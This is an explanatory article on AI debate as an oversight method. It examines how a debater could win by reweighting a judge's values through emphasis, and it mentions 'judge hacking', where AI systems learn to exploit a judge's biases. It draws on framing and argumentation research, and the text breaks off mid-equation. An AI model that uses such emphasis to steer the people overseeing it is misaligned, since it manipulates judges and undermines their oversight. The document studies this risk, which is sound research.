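# How Emphasis Shifts the Weight a Judge Gives to Values in AI Debate

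## What it means to shift the weight of a judge's values

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily judge alone. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and picks a winner. Researchers have mostly tested the method on questions with a right answer. But people also want help with many questions whose answers no one can look up, such as whether a city should permit a march by a group most residents despise. A debater can win on such a question without telling the judge anything new, by dwelling on something the judge already cares about until it counts for more in the verdict than it otherwise would have. This effect is called reweighting, a change in how much the judge's values count in one case while her general ranking of them stays the same.

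### How AI debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes debate as a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Both see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and a human judge picks the winner, following an instruction such as to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If this is right, a debater with a bad argument loses to an opponent who points out the flaw, because the judge can recognise the flaw once she is shown it, even if she would never have found it alone.

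In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may agree, but experimenters usually assign the answers, so one debater must defend the wrong one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using ten scientific and technological topics that few laypeople know well. Human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% afterwards. Judges who instead questioned a single AI adviser, assigned to argue for one answer, did not improve (51.3% before, 48.8% after). These percentages depend on an answer key, which the experimenters had because they wrote one true and one false statement for each item.

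### What goes missing without an answer key

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, measure a debate by its error, the distance between the winning answer and the true one. For a system of equations or a game of Go, anyone can establish who won, and the most convincing answer is also the most accurate. They warn that a misleading argument may beat the correct answer when the question is which restaurant to choose or which of two immigration policies is more beneficial. They still assume that these questions have a correct answer. For the restaurant, the error could be how dissatisfied the diner would be.

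In their simplest model, a question is a function *f* that gives every possible state of the world *w* a number between 0 and 1. Debaters may only reveal true features of *w*, and the judge ends with the average of *f* over all the worlds that fit what she has heard. If *f* depends on no more than *N* features and each debater may reveal *N* of them, the debate arrives at the truth, because either side can disclose everything that matters. The proof assumes that *f* is fixed, so it doesn't cover a shift in the judge's values. If *f* measures how good it would be to permit the march, for example, it includes the rate at which the judge trades liberty against danger. A debater who reweights those values changes the *f* that the judge applies without changing *w*, and disclosing every fact does not prevent this.

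The lack of an answer key also makes it harder to catch "judge hacking," Carro and colleagues' term for AI systems learning to exploit a judge's biases. When there is a key, researchers can see that debaters have started to win with false answers. Without one, they can't tell from the results whether a winning debater argued well or merely learned where to direct the judge's attention.

Irving and colleagues grant that someone could trust debate to tell a photograph of a cat from one of a dog and still be sceptical about using it for complex moral questions. They also worry about judgments that combine many considerations, since a debate follows a single line of argument. They propose letting one debater summarise the evidence and the other attack any part of the summary, which they expect to work perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition. But free speech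 and broken bones have no common unit. The judge has to decide how much each one counts before she can add them up, and a debater can influence that decision.

### A passport and a longing for quiet

The holiday example in *AI safety via debate* shows what debate does well. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about where the judge should go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska, and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice then says that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Both passport claims tell the judge something she did not know, and inventing either would be risky because the opponent can expose it.

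Suppose Alice leaves out the passport and instead says, "Think how quiet it is up there, and how long you have wanted some quiet." The judge already knew that Alaska is quiet and that she was tired of noise. Her belief content, meaning what she takes to be true about the case, hasn't changed, yet she may now choose Alaska. Bob has nothing to refute, so he can only respond by drawing her attention to the sea.

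In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes split the holiday question into smaller ones about which climates the traveller likes, what the flights cost and whether the passport is ready. A debate can settle the last two, but only the traveller can say which climates she likes, and her answer may depend on whether somebody has just been describing snow or surf. Irving and colleagues come closest to this issue when they allow Alice to argue that Bali and Alaska are too dissimilar to compare. To beat her, Bob has to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets in the judge's eyes, and that depends on how much weight the judge gives each advantage.

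### Three things a debater can do at the rally

Holidays are a matter of taste, and the stakes are low. A rally by a hate group is a harder case, and researchers on framing have used it for decades. *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, by Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, found that people tolerated the Ku Klux Klan more after a news story about free speech than after one about public order. Suppose a judge has to say whether the city should permit such a rally. She cares about both free speech and public safety, and before the debate she leans slightly toward refusing.

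The debater arguing for the permit can *link* the answer to a value without changing the weight the judge gives that value. It might argue that the city refused the group because of its opinions and that the official reason, traffic, is a pretext. The judge already gives free speech a lot of weight, and the argument persuades her that a refusal would violate it. The opponent can contest this, for instance by showing that the city has refused every march on that route.

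It can also *reweight*. The debater opens with free speech, returns to it in every turn, and describes the whole dispute as a test of whether unpopular people may speak, but offers no facts about the permit office. The judge already knew that the rally involved speech and that it might turn violent, and she still believes both. But she now thinks of speech first, and that tips the verdict. If someone asks her the next day how she ranks the two values in general, she gives the same answer she would have given a week earlier.

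The debater can instead try to *change the judge's priorities*. It might argue that free speech always outranks safety, because people who cannot complain soon lose their other protections. A judge who accepts this will also decide other cases differently, such as those about protests outside clinics or threatening posts online.

Reweighting lies between linking and changing the judge's priorities. Like linking, it leaves her general ranking of values alone, so she can honestly say that she decided by her own values. Like an attempt to change her priorities, it moves her verdict without teaching her anything about the rally, so the opponent has no false statement to expose. Scholars disagree about whether a debater who wins this way has persuaded the judge or manipulated her.

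In principle, an experimenter could tell the three apart by asking the judge further questions. If her beliefs about the permit office have changed, the debater has linked. If her verdicts on clinics and online threats have also changed, but her beliefs about them have not, her priorities have probably moved. If only her verdict on the rally has changed, the remaining explanation is reweighting. Carro and colleagues used a similar design for beliefs. After a debate on one subtopic, they asked some judges about a related one to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which they describe as transfer, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is not evidence of transfer. The same design would suit values if a second case replaced the second subtopic.

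### Salience, weight and value priority

The *salience* of a consideration is how readily it comes to the judge's mind and holds her attention. Its *weight* is how much it counts in her verdict on this case. A *value priority* is how she ranks two values in general.

Salience and weight often rise together, but a salient detail can carry little weight. The judge may be unable to stop picturing the group's robes and torches and still decide that costumes are no reason to refuse a permit. A value can also have high priority in general but carry little weight in a particular case. Someone who ranks safety above free speech may rule for the rally without changing that ranking, because forty elderly men with placards pose very little danger.

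Argumentation theory has a counterpart to the idea of a value priority. In work by Bench-Capon (2003), cited in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), an audience accepts or rejects an argument partly according to the values it promotes and how the audience ranks them. Li and colleagues study which values appear in the text of debates, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten broad values. These include self-direction, which covers autonomy and freedom of choice, and security, which covers safety and public order. On 60 topics from Chinese competitive debating, debates written by AI systems touched on at least as many of the ten values as human debates did, but the appeals within single turns were more scattered. These scores describe only the text of the debates, and a speech can mention safety many times without changing how much weight a listener gives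 it.

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, draws the same distinction between a frame in communication, which is what a speaker emphasises, and a frame in thought, which is what a person treats as relevant. A framing effect occurs when the first shapes the second. This can happen without changing the verdict, so an observer who records only verdicts can miss it. In research by Kinder and Sanders that Druckman recounts, white Americans opposed affirmative action whether it was described as an undeserved advantage or as reverse discrimination. Their opposition drew largely on racial considerations such as prejudice under the first description, and on the threat they saw to their own group's interests under the second.

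### Emphasis framing and equivalence framing

Druckman separates two bodies of research that are both called framing. *Equivalence framing* states the same fact in different but logically equivalent words. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everybody and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In that group, 78% chose the second programme, though the outcomes were the same as those described to the first group.

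*Emphasis framing* describes an issue so that one consideration stands out from others that also bear on it. Sniderman and Theriault, whose work Druckman also reports, found that people tended to support more government spending on the poor when the question presented it as a chance for poor people to get ahead, and to oppose it when the question presented it as a cause of higher taxes. These are different effects, and the spending may have both.

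This difference affects how one can criticize the judge. People who choose the certain option in one wording of the disease problem and the gamble in the other have contradicted themselves, and they can see it when the two versions are side by side. They violate what Druckman calls preference invariance, the standard that a preference should not depend on arbitrary features of how someone describes the choice. A judge who permits the rally after hearing about speech, but would have refused it after hearing about safety, has not broken so obvious a rule of logic, because both considerations bear on the case and the facts don't determine how much each should count. Reweighting in debate therefore belongs with emphasis framing, and evidence from the disease problem and similar problems should be applied to it only with care.

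### Where the borders blur

The three moves at the rally are easier to separate in theory than in a transcript, because emphasis can also change beliefs about the facts. A judge who hears one debater return to public safety again and again may infer that the debater knows of some danger, and she then raises her estimate of the risk although nobody has stated a figure. Similarly, a respondent who had never connected spending on the poor with taxes learns of the connection from the question's wording. In these cases belief content and weight change together, and an experimenter who did not measure beliefs separately could not tell which one changed the person's judgment.

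The first mention of a value that the judge had overlooked is also hard to classify. If she had thought of the rally only as a policing problem, then telling her "this is also about speech" raises the weight she gives speech from zero. This could be called linking, because she has learned that the value applies, or reweighting, because with a moment's thought she would have said she already knew. By the fifth repetition she has nothing left to learn, so there is no longer a reason to call it linking.

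Reweighting can also be hard to distinguish from a change of priorities, because people may have no settled ranking for a debater to leave alone. Druckman discusses an old survey question on whether the United States should let in newspaper reporters from Communist countries. When interviewers asked it by itself, 36% said yes. When they first asked whether a Communist country should let in American reporters, 73% said yes. The earlier question had made even-handedness salient, and for many respondents it then outweighed their dislike of Communism, though nobody had argued that it should. They may have ranked fairness higher all along and needed a reminder, or they may never have compared the two before, and the percentages fit both explanations. Similarly, a judge who hears free speech stressed in many debates may come to rank it higher permanently, even if no single debate changed her mind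 about it.

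## Models of how emphasis changes a verdict

Three kinds of formal model explain how a judge can reverse her verdict on the rally without changing her general ranking of free speech and public safety. Political scientists who study framing treat the verdict as a weighted sum of considerations. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List model the judge as applying a fixed ranking to whichever reasons are on her mind. Computer scientists who study argumentation treat the verdict as the outcome of a contest between arguments, in which her ranking of values determines which attacks succeed. The models often give the same verdict, but they differ when a debater repeats a point the judge already has in mind.

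### A weighted sum of considerations

Framing researchers usually borrow their model from the psychology of attitudes. In the version that Dennis Chong and James Druckman give in *Framing Theory* (2007), a person's attitude toward a proposal is a sum over the considerations that bear on it:

attitude = Σ *w*ᵢ × *e*ᵢ

The evaluation *e*ᵢ is how far consideration *i* favors the proposal (a positive number) or disfavors it (a negative one). The weight *w*ᵢ is how much that consideration counts, and the weights sum to 1.

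Suppose the judge rates considerations from −5 (strongly against the rally) to +5 (strongly for it), and gives free speech +3 and public safety −4. If she weights the two equally, her attitude is (.5 × 3) + (.5 × −4) = −0.5, and she forbids the rally. If a debater then gets her to dwell on speech, so that the weights become .6 and .4, the sum is (.6 × 3) + (.4 × −4) = +0.2, and she allows it, even though she thinks the rally is as dangerous as before. With these ratings, the verdict changes when the weight on speech passes 4/7, or about .57, so a small shift from equal weights is enough. If she had rated speech at only +1, the debater would have had to raise its weight above .8.

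If the opponent then shows that some of the marchers have been buying weapons, the weights stay at .6 and .4, but the evaluation for safety falls from −4 to −5. The sum is now −0.2, and the judge forbids the rally again. An observer who saw only the switch from allowing to forbidding could not tell whether the opponent had changed the judge's beliefs or returned her weights to .5 and .5. Even the exact score would not show whether her beliefs or her weights had changed, because the original evaluations also give −0.2 when speech has a weight of about .54. An experimenter would have to ask the judge about her beliefs and her weights separately.

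Because the weights sum to 1, any weight added to speech is taken from safety. The debater arguing for the permit never has to claim that the danger is small or that safety is unimportant. In the extreme case, safety never comes to the judge's mind, speech has all the weight, and her score is +3, so she strongly favours a rally that she would otherwise have forbidden.

Because of the same constraint, a debater can hurt their case by adding a weak argument in its favour. Suppose the judge's total is +0.2 and the debater adds that the rally will bring customers to the cafés, which the judge rates at +0.5. If this point takes a tenth of the total weight, all of it from speech, the sum becomes (.5 × 3) + (.1 × 0.5) + (.4 × −4) = −0.05, and the judge now forbids the rally.

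In this model, linking changes an evaluation and reweighting changes the weights. The formula covers one case at a time, so it has no term for a change in the judge's value priorities. Such a change would appear only across cases, for example if she began to give speech more weight whenever it was at stake. The formula also doesn't specify where the weights come from, and some psychologists hold that people construct them while judging.

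### How a consideration comes to carry weight

Chong and Druckman describe three steps between a debater's words and the judge's verdict. A consideration must first be *available*, meaning the judge has it in memory and understands it. For example, an appeal to the rule against prior restraint, the legal doctrine that governments should not ban speech in advance, will not sway a judge who has never heard of it unless the debater explains it first.

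The consideration must also be *accessible*, meaning active enough in memory to come to mind when the judge decides. Frequent or recent mention makes it more accessible, which is why the debater in the reweighting example opens with free speech and returns to it in every turn. Finally, the consideration must be *applicable*, which depends on how relevant and strong the judge finds it in the case.

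This last step is not always conscious. According to Chong and Druckman, people evaluate a frame deliberately when they have a motive, such as a personal stake in the issue, or when they hear opposing frames. Otherwise they tend to rely on whatever the message has made accessible. The robes and torches may therefore sway an inattentive judge when a more careful one would set them aside. Researchers have tested these steps with single frames and with opposing ones.

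AI debate seems to supply both conditions for conscious evaluation, because the judge has a task to perform and an opponent always replies. This is a reason to expect that she will discard irrelevant appeals, but a weaker reason to expect that she will resist reweighting. Free speech and public safety are both plainly relevant to the rally, and she still has to decide how much each one counts. Checking for relevance lets her discard the torches, but it doesn't determine whether speech should have a weight of .5 or .6.

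### A fixed ranking applied to changing reasons

On the standard theory of rational choice, a person's basic preferences never change, so the judge can change her mind about the permit only if she learns something about what is likely to happen. In *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, Dietrich and List (2013) allow that she may also change it because different reasons have come to motivate her.

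Their model has two parts. The *motivational state* *M* is the set of reasons that currently motivate the person. The *weighing relation* ranks combinations of reasons. She prefers option *x* to option *y* when the weighing relation ranks the reasons in *M* that are true of *x* above those true of *y*. Reasons outside *M* don't affect her preference. *M* can change from one occasion to the next, while the weighing relation stays the same.

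Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, illustrate this with a choice of cakes that may be sweet, healthy, both or neither. In the eater's weighing relation, a cake that is both sweet and healthy ranks first, then one that is only healthy, then one that is only sweet, then one that is neither. When she has both properties in mind, she takes a cake that is only healthy over one that is only sweet. When only sweetness is salient, she takes the sweet one, although her weighing relation is the same.

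In the rally example, permitting the march has the property that an unpopular group can speak, and refusing it has the property that the streets stay safe. Suppose the judge ranks safety above speech. If both properties motivate her, she refuses the permit. If only speech motivates her, she permits the march, because refusing has no property that she cares about at that moment. She still ranks safety first in general. This is pure reweighting, except that safety drops out of her judgment entirely instead of losing part of its weight.

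Dietrich and List derive the weighing relation from two axioms. Under the first, a person is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both. Under the second, her preference between two options stays the same when she acquires new motivating reasons that are true of neither. They prove that, given a technical condition on the set of possible motivational states, a person satisfies both axioms if and only if a single weighing relation can represent her preferences in every state.

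The second axiom appears to rule out winning a debate by raising something that is true of neither answer. Dietrich and List consider a diner who prefers McDonald's to a vegan restaurant but reverses this preference when he starts thinking about Bordeaux wine, although neither place sells wine. They reply that thinking about wine also made him think about whether the food is sophisticated, which is true of the vegan restaurant. A debater could do something similar by describing dissidents in a foreign prison. The prison has nothing to do with the permit, but describing it may lead the judge to think about officials silencing their critics, and she might see a refusal as an example of that. The reply is plausible, but it makes the axiom hard to test, because a defender can always suppose that another reason also came to mind.

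In a simple version of the model, each reason has a fixed number, and the judge adds up the numbers of the motivating reasons that are true of each option. Suppose speech is worth 3 and safety 4. Refusing wins by 4 to 3 when the judge has both in mind, and permitting wins by 3 to 0 when the judge has only speech in mind. The debater arguing for permitting can also win while the judge still has safety in mind. If it makes a third reason salient, such as treating all applicants for permits alike, and the judge values this at 2, permitting wins by 5 to 4. Dietrich and List call these numbers weights, but they belong to the fixed part of the model, so they are more like value priorities than like the weights in the weighted sum. They also don't have to sum to 1. If the point about the cafés is worth anything to the judge, it can only help the debater who makes it.

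The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theory a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory with some added flexibility. Multi-attribute utility theory scores each option on several attributes and combines the scores, and the simple version above does this with whichever attributes are salient. But in the general model, the value of one reason can depend on which others are present. For example, a large police presence might count in favour of the permit when the judge is thinking about violence, but against it when she is thinking only about speech, because armed officers may frighten the speakers.

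The fixed ranking can also be incoherent. Dietrich and List describe a buyer choosing among a Hummer that is fast and big, a Beetle that is fast and environmentally friendly, and a hybrid that is big and environmentally friendly. Her weighing relation places speed above size, size above environmental friendliness, and environmental friendliness above speed. With any one set of properties in mind, she still ranks the three cars without contradiction. But if each comparison makes a different pair of properties salient, she can prefer the Beetle to the hybrid, the hybrid to the Hummer, and the Hummer to the Beetle. Debaters who argued about two options at a time could lead such a judge to circular preferences without changing her underlying ranking.

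### What puts a reason on the judge's mind

Dietrich and List leave it to psychology to explain how a reason comes to motivate someone, but they sketch three possibilities. A person may only need to grasp the distinction in the abstract. Or she may need to understand it qualitatively, as when a policy maker knows that an invasion would mean war but isn't moved by this until he understands what a war involves. Or the reason may need to hold her attention. The right tactic in a debate depends on which of these is true. If qualitative understanding matters, the opponent of the rally should describe in detail what happened to a bystander who was hit by a bottle, even though the judge already knows that bottles injure people. If attention is enough, mentioning the danger at the right moment should work.

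Some reasons may also crowd out others. *Where do preferences come from?* gives the example of Richard Titmuss's comparison of unpaid blood donation in Britain with paid donation in the United States, which suggested that people who think about the money may lose sight of the good they are doing. If talk of constitutional rights similarly crowds out thoughts of broken windows, a debater can make the judge stop thinking about safety without mentioning it.

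This freedom raises the worry that the model could fit any verdict, since a researcher could always decide afterwards which reasons had been salient. Dietrich and List answer that a usable theory needs further hypotheses about which motivational states are possible, which observable contexts (such as the framing of a question) produce them, and what the weighing relation is. They show that even one restriction has testable consequences. For example, if at most three properties can be salient at once, a person can sort her options into at most eight (2³) levels of preference. The rally has only two options, so it can't test this limit. A researcher would instead have to specify before the debate which reasons each speech will make salient, and then check whether the verdicts follow.

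Dietrich and List doubt that one can generally keep preferences fixed, as an economist might prefer, and explain every change as a response to information. On that account, the judge would have to change her probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, and she could never have been wholly unaware of a relevant outcome. She would also have no reason to protect herself against her own later preferences, yet people do this. Dietrich and List mention a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he can predict how tempting the wine will seem once he is inside. A judge who expects a skilled debater to take over her attention could likewise write down, before the debate, how she means to treat speech and safety.

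A judge can also have a good reason to reverse a verdict. In Dietrich and List's (2016) *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, people can care about features of the context as well as features of the options. Their example is a professor who votes for a university reform if the dean and president followed the proper procedure, and against the same reform if they did not. She cares about procedure both times, so a change in emphasis does not explain her votes. Similarly, a judge might permit the rally after one debate and refuse it after another because the debater for the permit misled her the second time. An experimenter who compared only the verdicts could mistake this for a framing effect.

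### Arguments that attack one another

The models described so far cover the judge's thinking but leave out the structure of the debate. Value-based argumentation frameworks start from that structure. They build on the work of the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who represented a dispute as a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Dung's approach can show which positions are defensible, but when two arguments attack each other, it often gives no reason to prefer either.

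Bench-Capon's *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* addresses disputes in which neither side can prove the other wrong. Following the philosopher Chaïm Perelman, he holds that the strength of an argument in such a dispute depends on the social values it advances. His model therefore attaches a value to each argument, and each audience ranks the values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon state in *Value-based Argumentation* that an attack fails if the audience ranks the attacked argument's value above the attacker's, and otherwise succeeds. An audience can thus accept that an objection is relevant and still find that it fails.

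Suppose one debater argues that the city should permit the rally because unpopular groups must be able to speak, and the other argues that it should refuse because people will get hurt. Each argument attacks the other. If a judge ranks safety above speech, the safety argument's attack succeeds and the speech argument's attack fails, so she refuses the permit. A judge with the opposite ranking permits the rally. More generally, each ranking yields exactly one set of surviving arguments, as long as no cycle of attacks runs entirely through arguments with the same value.

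Facts need separate treatment, because a judge shouldn't be able to dismiss evidence by ranking some value above it. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that all parties rank highest, in a passage reproduced in the blog adilatwork's reading notes on the paper (2007). He writes that whether to prefer life to property is a matter of choice, but that denying facts is wishful thinking. If the debater for the permit shows that the threats of violence were a hoax, this attack defeats the safety argument, and the argument for speech survives however the judge ranks speech and safety.

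Repetition has no effect in this model. A speech that makes the free-speech argument five times still contains one argument, promoting one value, with the same attacks as before. If the judge ranks safety higher, she refuses the permit however many times she hears the argument. To represent a debater who wins by emphasis, a modeller would have to change the judge's ranking, which reweighting leaves unchanged, or treat her as having forgotten the safety argument.

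The model handles linking better. The rally's opponent might argue that frightened residents will stay home and keep their opinions to themselves, so refusing the permit also protects speech. For a judge who ranks speech above safety, this is a much better argument than one about injuries. Both sides now appeal to the same value, so both attacks succeed and her ranking no longer decides the case. In the original framework, though, each argument promotes only one value. *Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2007) extends the framework to arguments that promote several, so it can represent a speech about residents who are both in danger and afraid to talk.

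*Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, by Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, incorporates the framework into a formal system that constructs arguments from premises and rules. Other extensions also let the parties argue about the ranking of values. Unlike the weighted sum, none of these extensions accounts for how much a decision affects each value. If safety ranks above speech, a small risk to safety defeats a large loss of speech. A judge applying that ranking can permit a march by forty elderly men with placards only if someone produces a further argument, for instance that such a group poses no real danger.

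### What an opponent can undo

We can compare the models by following one judge through several debates. In general, she ranks safety above speech. Her evaluations are the original +3 and −4, and she starts with equal weights.

| What happens in the debate | Weighted sum | Dietrich and List's model | Value-based argumentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both values are in play, with equal emphasis | Refuse (−0.5) | Refuse | Refuse |
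| One debater keeps stressing speech, and safety stays in mind | Permit, once speech has a weight above 4/7 | Refuse | Refuse |
| Only speech comes up, and the judge never thinks of safety | Permit (+3) | Permit | Permit |
| The opponent then raises safety | Depends on how far the weights move back | Refuse, unless speech crowds safety out | Refuse |
| A debater proves that there is no danger | Permit | Permit | Permit |

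The difference in the second row matters most for AI debate. A capable debater will nearly always mention the strongest consideration on its side, so the judge will seldom overlook safety altogether. In Dietrich and List's model, this mostly solves the problem. Once each debater has raised every property that favours its answer, the judge applies her whole weighing relation, and it makes no difference who spoke longer or more vividly. This resembles Kovařík and Carey's result about disclosing facts, but the conclusion holds only if the judge can keep all the properties in mind together. If thinking about speech makes her lose sight of safety, and vice versa, whoever spoke last may win.

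Under the weighted sum, the opponent has to win back enough of the weight that the first debater moved to speech, not just mention safety. If one debater raises the weight of speech from .5 to .6 and an equally effective opponent lowers it by the same amount, the judge's score returns to −0.5 and she refuses the permit. If a less effective opponent lowers the weight only to .58, the score is +0.06 and she permits the rally. The better debater then decides the case, even though the judge has heard both sides and has both values in mind. The formula does not specify how much weight a given speech moves, whether a reply cancels it, or whether hearing both sides makes the judge think harder about each, so these have to be measured in experiments.

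Value-based argumentation gives the opponent the most protection, because if the judge ranks safety higher, the opponent needs to state the safety argument only once. But this result follows from leaving attention out of the model, so it isn't evidence that real judges are this steady. The framework is more useful as a description of a judge who applies her ranking consistently, which experimenters could compare with how real judges behave.

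## Experiments in which people hear one frame

The weighted-sum model shows how a debater could win by shifting weight from one consideration to another, but not how much weight a message can shift. To find out, researchers give one group a message that stresses one consideration and another group a message that stresses a rival one, then compare the groups' verdicts. These experiments show the effect one side's emphasis can have when nobody replies to it, as someone would in a debate.

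Messages usually contain information as well as emphasis. Viewers of a news story about danger at a rally also learn who might fight whom, and some may change their minds because of what they learned. The more information a frame contains, the harder it is to rule this out, so it helps to start with frames of a few words and work up to full newspaper articles.

### A phrase in front of a question

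The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked survey respondents whether they would allow a hate group to hold a political rally. Chong and Druckman report that 85% were in favour when the question began "Given the importance of free speech," and 45% when it began "Given the risk of violence."

The first phrase adds almost nothing to what respondents know. Nearly all of them have heard of free speech, and the phrase gives no evidence that this rally serves it. The second phrase is more informative because it presents the risk as a fact, and they know about the rally only from the question. Someone who had pictured a peaceful march now has a reason to expect fights. In the weighted sum, the phrase may therefore have lowered her evaluation of the rally's safety as well as giving safety more weight. "Given the importance of public safety" would have been a cleaner comparison,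 because it names a value without implying anything about the rally.

Survey answers also change when the wording stresses no consideration. Druckman cites surveys from the mid-1970s in which 44 to 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it, although the two answers have the same effect. If synonyms can produce a gap of more than 20 points, a change in weight may not explain all 40 points in the rally question. Some respondents may have had no settled opinion and given the answer that the wording seemed to suggest. We also can't tell which phrase in the rally question had the larger effect without knowing how many people allow the rally when the question has no opening phrase.

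### Two news stories about a Klan rally

Nelson and colleagues used much fuller frames. In their first experiment, participants watched one of two local television stories about the Klan rally, and those who saw the free speech story were more tolerant than those who saw the public order story. A second experiment presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service and found the same result. The replication is useful because two news stories can differ in many ways besides their theme, such as whom the reporter interviewed.

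They also tested two explanations, accessibility and perceived importance. Psychologists often measure accessibility by how quickly people respond to words related to a concept. Researchers measure perceived importance by asking people to rate how much a value matters to the issue. People rated the importance of public order differently depending on which story they saw, but the stories did not change how accessible free speech and public order were relative to each other.

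This bears on whether a debater can win over a judge who already has both values in mind. The weighted sum allows this, but Dietrich and List's model does not. If each value came to mind as easily after one story as after the other, but tolerance still differed, the weighted sum fits better. That result would also mean that a debater can raise a consideration's weight without making it more salient.

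The evidence for this is a null result, and a test of response speed could miss small differences in accessibility. But Slothuus (2008), in *More Than Weighting Cognitive Importance*, lists two later framing studies by other researchers that also tested accessibility and found no support for it. He adds that Chong and Druckman have since revived the idea for some audiences, though without testing it directly.

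The importance ratings are harder to interpret. A viewer may say that public order matters more because the story shifted her weights, or because it first changed her beliefs by convincing her that people would get hurt.

### Asking about beliefs as well

Thomas Nelson and Zoe Oxley tried to separate these explanations in *Issue Framing Effects on Belief Importance and Opinion* (1999). They measured both belief content and belief importance, and compared how well each explained the frame's effect on opinion. Slothuus counts their work among the evidence that frames change the importance of beliefs, but adds that it does not rule out effects on content.

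Another test compares how well-informed and poorly informed people respond to frames. If frames work by supplying information, they should affect poorly informed people most, since well-informed people would have heard most of it before. If frames work by reweighting, well-informed people should respond at least as much, because they already hold the considerations that the frame stresses. Nelson, Oxley and Clawson (1997) tested this experimentally in *Toward a Psychology of Framing Effects* and concluded that framing is "not merely persuasion" in the traditional sense of a change in beliefs. The test is not conclusive, because well-informed people also pay more attention to political messages and understand them better, so they could respond more even to a frame that works by informing them.

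Frames can change beliefs about a speech. *Interpreting and Tolerating Speech* reports an experiment in which participants read a story about a speech that sharply criticised American foreign policy. The researchers varied how political elites framed the speech, the speaker's apparent ethnicity, and what the speaker said. They measured participants' tolerance and what they inferred about the speaker's motives and the speech's likely consequences. LSE's *Americans' support for freedom of speech depends on who's doing the speaking*, which appears to summarise the same experiment, reports that the framing and the speaker's ethnicity affected judgments of both intent and consequences. Someone who tolerates a speech less because she now expects it to cause harm has changed a belief, but may still give each value the same weight as before.

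Some framing researchers would exclude such cases by definition. Nelson and Willey, whom Slothuus quotes, reserve the word "framing" for messages that reorganise what people already know without adding to it. Slothuus objects that this confuses a message with its effects. The same story about disorder at a Klan rally may lead a viewer who had already thought about disorder to give it more weight, and may give a new reason to a viewer who had never connected rallies with disorder. If he is right, a researcher cannot tell from a debater's speech alone whether it changes the weight of an existing consideration or adds a new one, because that depends on what the judge already had in mind.

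### A newspaper article with both sides in it

Slothuus tested this idea with students at seven Danish folk high schools, which offer non-degree courses to young adults. Students read an article, supposedly from the newspaper *Politiken*, about a government bill to cut welfare benefits after six months. The headline was either "More people to be forced into jobs" or "New bill creates more poverty." A control group read about terrorism instead. Most students had given their opinion on such cuts five to fourteen days earlier.

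He wanted the two articles to differ mainly in emphasis. Both stated how the bill would work and how much money families and single people could lose. According to his description, both summarised each side's position. The emphasis came from the headline, the opening and the quotations.

On a scale from 0 to 1, average support for the bill was .55 after the job article, .36 after the poverty article and .44 in the control group. The gap between the two article groups is a little more than one step on the original seven-point scale. Among students who took part in both sessions, support rose from .44 to .54 after the job article and fell from .43 to .38 after the poverty article. The evidence for the fall is weaker. Slothuus used one-sided tests, which count only changes in the predicted direction. Under the more common two-sided test, neither the fall nor the poverty group's difference from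 the control group would be significant at the 5% level.

He then compared students' ratings of importance with their ratings of belief content. In the importance ratings, students judged how much each of five considerations should matter in debating benefit rates. In the belief ratings, they rated explanations of why people are on welfare. "Internal" explanations blame the recipients, for example for not trying hard enough to find work, and "external" ones blame things like bad luck or the economy.

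| Measure (0 to 1) | After the job article | After the poverty article | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the bill | .55 | .36 | Yes |
| Importance of an incentive to work | .78 | .70 | Yes |
| Importance that nobody is poor | .86 | .91 | Yes |
| Importance of limiting the cost | .41 | .35 | Yes |
| Importance of preventing fraud | .75 | .70 | No |
| Importance of decent living conditions | .74 | .75 | No |
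| Internal explanations | .46 | .39 | Yes |
| External explanations | .51 | .53 | No |

Readers of the job article gave more importance to incentives and also blamed recipients more for being on welfare. The differences were small, about a third of a step on a five-point scale for incentives and slightly less for blame.

The articles make the change in beliefs easy to understand. In the job article, the Minister of Employment claims that some people flatly refuse to take a job. In the poverty article, the head of an association of social service managers replies that most recipients are highly motivated but lack the skills employers want. These factual claims conflict, and a student who believed either speaker had learned something about the unemployed. The experiment therefore shows that one-sided news can change opinions, but not that emphasis alone changed them.

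### From importance ratings to weights

Researchers usually infer reweighting through mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a treatment's effect passes through some intermediate step. Let *X* be 1 for readers of the job article and 0 for readers of the poverty article. Let *M* be a reader's rating of the importance of work incentives, and *Y* her support for the bill. Leaving out random error, the researcher estimates two equations:

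*M* = *i*₁ + *aX*

*Y* = *i*₂ + *c*′*X* + *bM*

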